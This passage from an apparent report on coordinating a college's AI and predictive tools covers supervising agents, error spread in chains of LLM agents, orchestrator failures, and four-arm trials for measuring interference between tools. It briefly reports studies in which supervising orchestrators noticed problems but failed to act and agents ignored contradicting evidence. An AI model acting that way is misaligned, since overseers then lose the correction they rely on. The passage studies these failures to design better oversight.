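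*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple theory of why supervision reduces errors. Suppose each of four tools makes a mistake about a student 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is about 8 percent. If a supervisor catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 2 percent. That detection rate would produce a reduction about as large as the one Kim and colleagues measured. However, a supervisor that runs on the same underlying model as the tools may miss the mistakes they make.

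Mistakes can spread a long way if nobody catches them early. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error in the first stage of a chain of Claude agents. The error corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain, an increase of about 0.9 for each extra stage. Unclear instructions often did less damage because later agents partly recovered, and mistakes in using a software tool didn't spread at all.

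Agents also seem to handle missing information better than false information. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a small study of tax decisions, found that every arrangement of agents could tolerate a temporary failure of a tool they used, but a false record in the correct format made all of them less accurate. The broken card reader also caused harm by producing a false record. If it had reported a fault instead of an absence, the compliance tool would have had no absence to count.

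Supervisors don't necessarily fix the problems they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original mistake and the first visible symptom. One of the systems, Magentic-One, has an orchestrator that keeps a ledger of progress. The orchestrator detected trouble in 41 percent of the failed runs but didn't respond effectively. In 90 percent of them, the agents had evidence that contradicted the mistake but didn't use it.

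The orchestrator can also fail. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) argues this is the main weakness of centrally run teams, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) warns that a central controller may become a single point of failure as the number of agents grows. If Calder's supervising agent misread the aid rules, it could give all four tools the same bad instruction.

A supervising agent therefore looks more useful for stopping actions than for choosing them. It could check each proposed action against the student's other records, hold any that might make the student lose money or a place on a course, and send those cases to a named person. Someone would still have to decide beforehand how the agent should weigh the four metrics.

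### Testing the tools together

An inventory is probably the easiest place to start. For each tool, Calder would list the records it reads and changes, the students and staff it contacts, the actions it can take, and the person responsible for it. The dean would have learned from this list that the compliance tool read the attendance register. The list would also reduce the checking, because the college could start with pairs of tools that share a record or can affect the same student's money.

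The inventory needs to be kept with a log of which predictions staff or software acted on. An entry might record that the attendance tool flagged Dana on Monday, the dean's office phoned her on Tuesday, and she agreed to see a tutor. The log would help when Calder retrains its models, though similar records were only a partial fix in the hospital simulation by Vaid and colleagues.

Calder could test whether two tools interfere by randomly assigning students to get neither tool, only the first, only the second, or both. The table shows invented retention rates for such a trial of attendance texts and adviser calls.

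| | No adviser calls | Adviser calls |
|---|---|---|
| No attendance texts | 60% | 65% |
| Attendance texts | 64% | 66% |

Without the texts, the calls raise retention by 5 points. With the texts, they raise it by only 2. The difference is the interaction:

Interaction = both − first only − second only + neither = 66 − 64 − 65 + 60 = −3 points

If the tools didn't affect each other, retention with both would be 69 percent. Using both is still better than using either alone, but Calder would gain 6 points, not the 9 it would expect from adding the results of two separate pilots. A positive interaction would mean that each tool made the other more effective.

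An interaction of zero doesn't prove that the tools are harmless together. In the original two-tool example, retention changed by 0 with neither tool, −12 with the grades tool alone, +8 with the retention tool alone and −4 with both. The interaction is −4 + 12 − 8 + 0 = 0, although the grades tool seriously damages retention. The damage is visible when the grades tool alone is compared with neither tool, so Calder has to record both metrics in all four arms.

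Trachtman's experiment with meditation and meal recording had these four arms. For meditation, the interaction was 6.6 − 8.8 + 2.8 = 0.6 points, so the combined effect of the two sets of messages was almost the sum of their separate effects. For meal recording, it was 11.6 − 16.6 + 2.4 = −2.6 points. Most of the interference between the two sets was therefore ordinary spillover, which occurred even when people got only one set.

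The main obstacle is sample size. With 1,500 students in each arm, Calder could estimate the average effect of one tool on retention to within about 2.5 points either way. The margin for the interaction would be about 5 points, so Calder couldn't distinguish an interaction of −3 points from zero. Halving that margin would take four times as many students, or 24,000. Several colleges could run the trial together, or Calder could begin with outcomes that are easier to measure precisely, such as the share of classes attended.

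Sharing advisers across all four arms would also distort the comparison, because flags for one group would reduce the help available to the others, including the group with neither tool. Calder could reduce this effect by giving each arm its own advisers, or by switching the tools on and off in different departments.

Some students would miss help they might have received. That is easier to defend when there are 60 conversations for 160 flags, because most flags already go without a conversation and a lottery is at least fair. Calder could randomly delay some suspensions within the time the rules allow and see whether fewer students left, but it shouldn't randomly exempt students from legal requirements.

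Even this trial would only show whether the tools interfere with each other. To test a remedy, Calder would need a fifth arm in which students got both tools under a coordinating rule, such as a single adviser or a limit on messages. Comparing that arm with the one in which both tools ran separately would measure the benefit of coordination.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
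|---|---|---|
| One adviser or team with authority | Contradictory actions, and nobody responsible for the student as a whole | Strong trials of ASAP and BARR, but they also tested extra support; weak for coordination alone |
| One queue with a limit | Too many messages or flags | Moderate, from company experiments on notifications; none in education |
| Floors under other metrics | One tool badly damaging another office's metric | Weak, from company practice and worked examples |
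| Rule protecting each student | A serious loss, such as a grant, that an average would hide | Reasoning from cases; no trial |
| Charges or difference rewards | Offices ignoring their effects on each other | Strong in theory, if the college can estimate spillovers; untested in colleges |
| Supervising agent | Errors spreading from one agent to another | Mixed, from laboratory tests of agents with a shared goal |
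| Inventory and log | Hidden connections, and models that learn from unrecorded help | Reasoning, with limited support from a hospital simulation |
| Four-arm trial | Separate pilots that hide spillovers and interactions | Well-established method; no example found with these tools |
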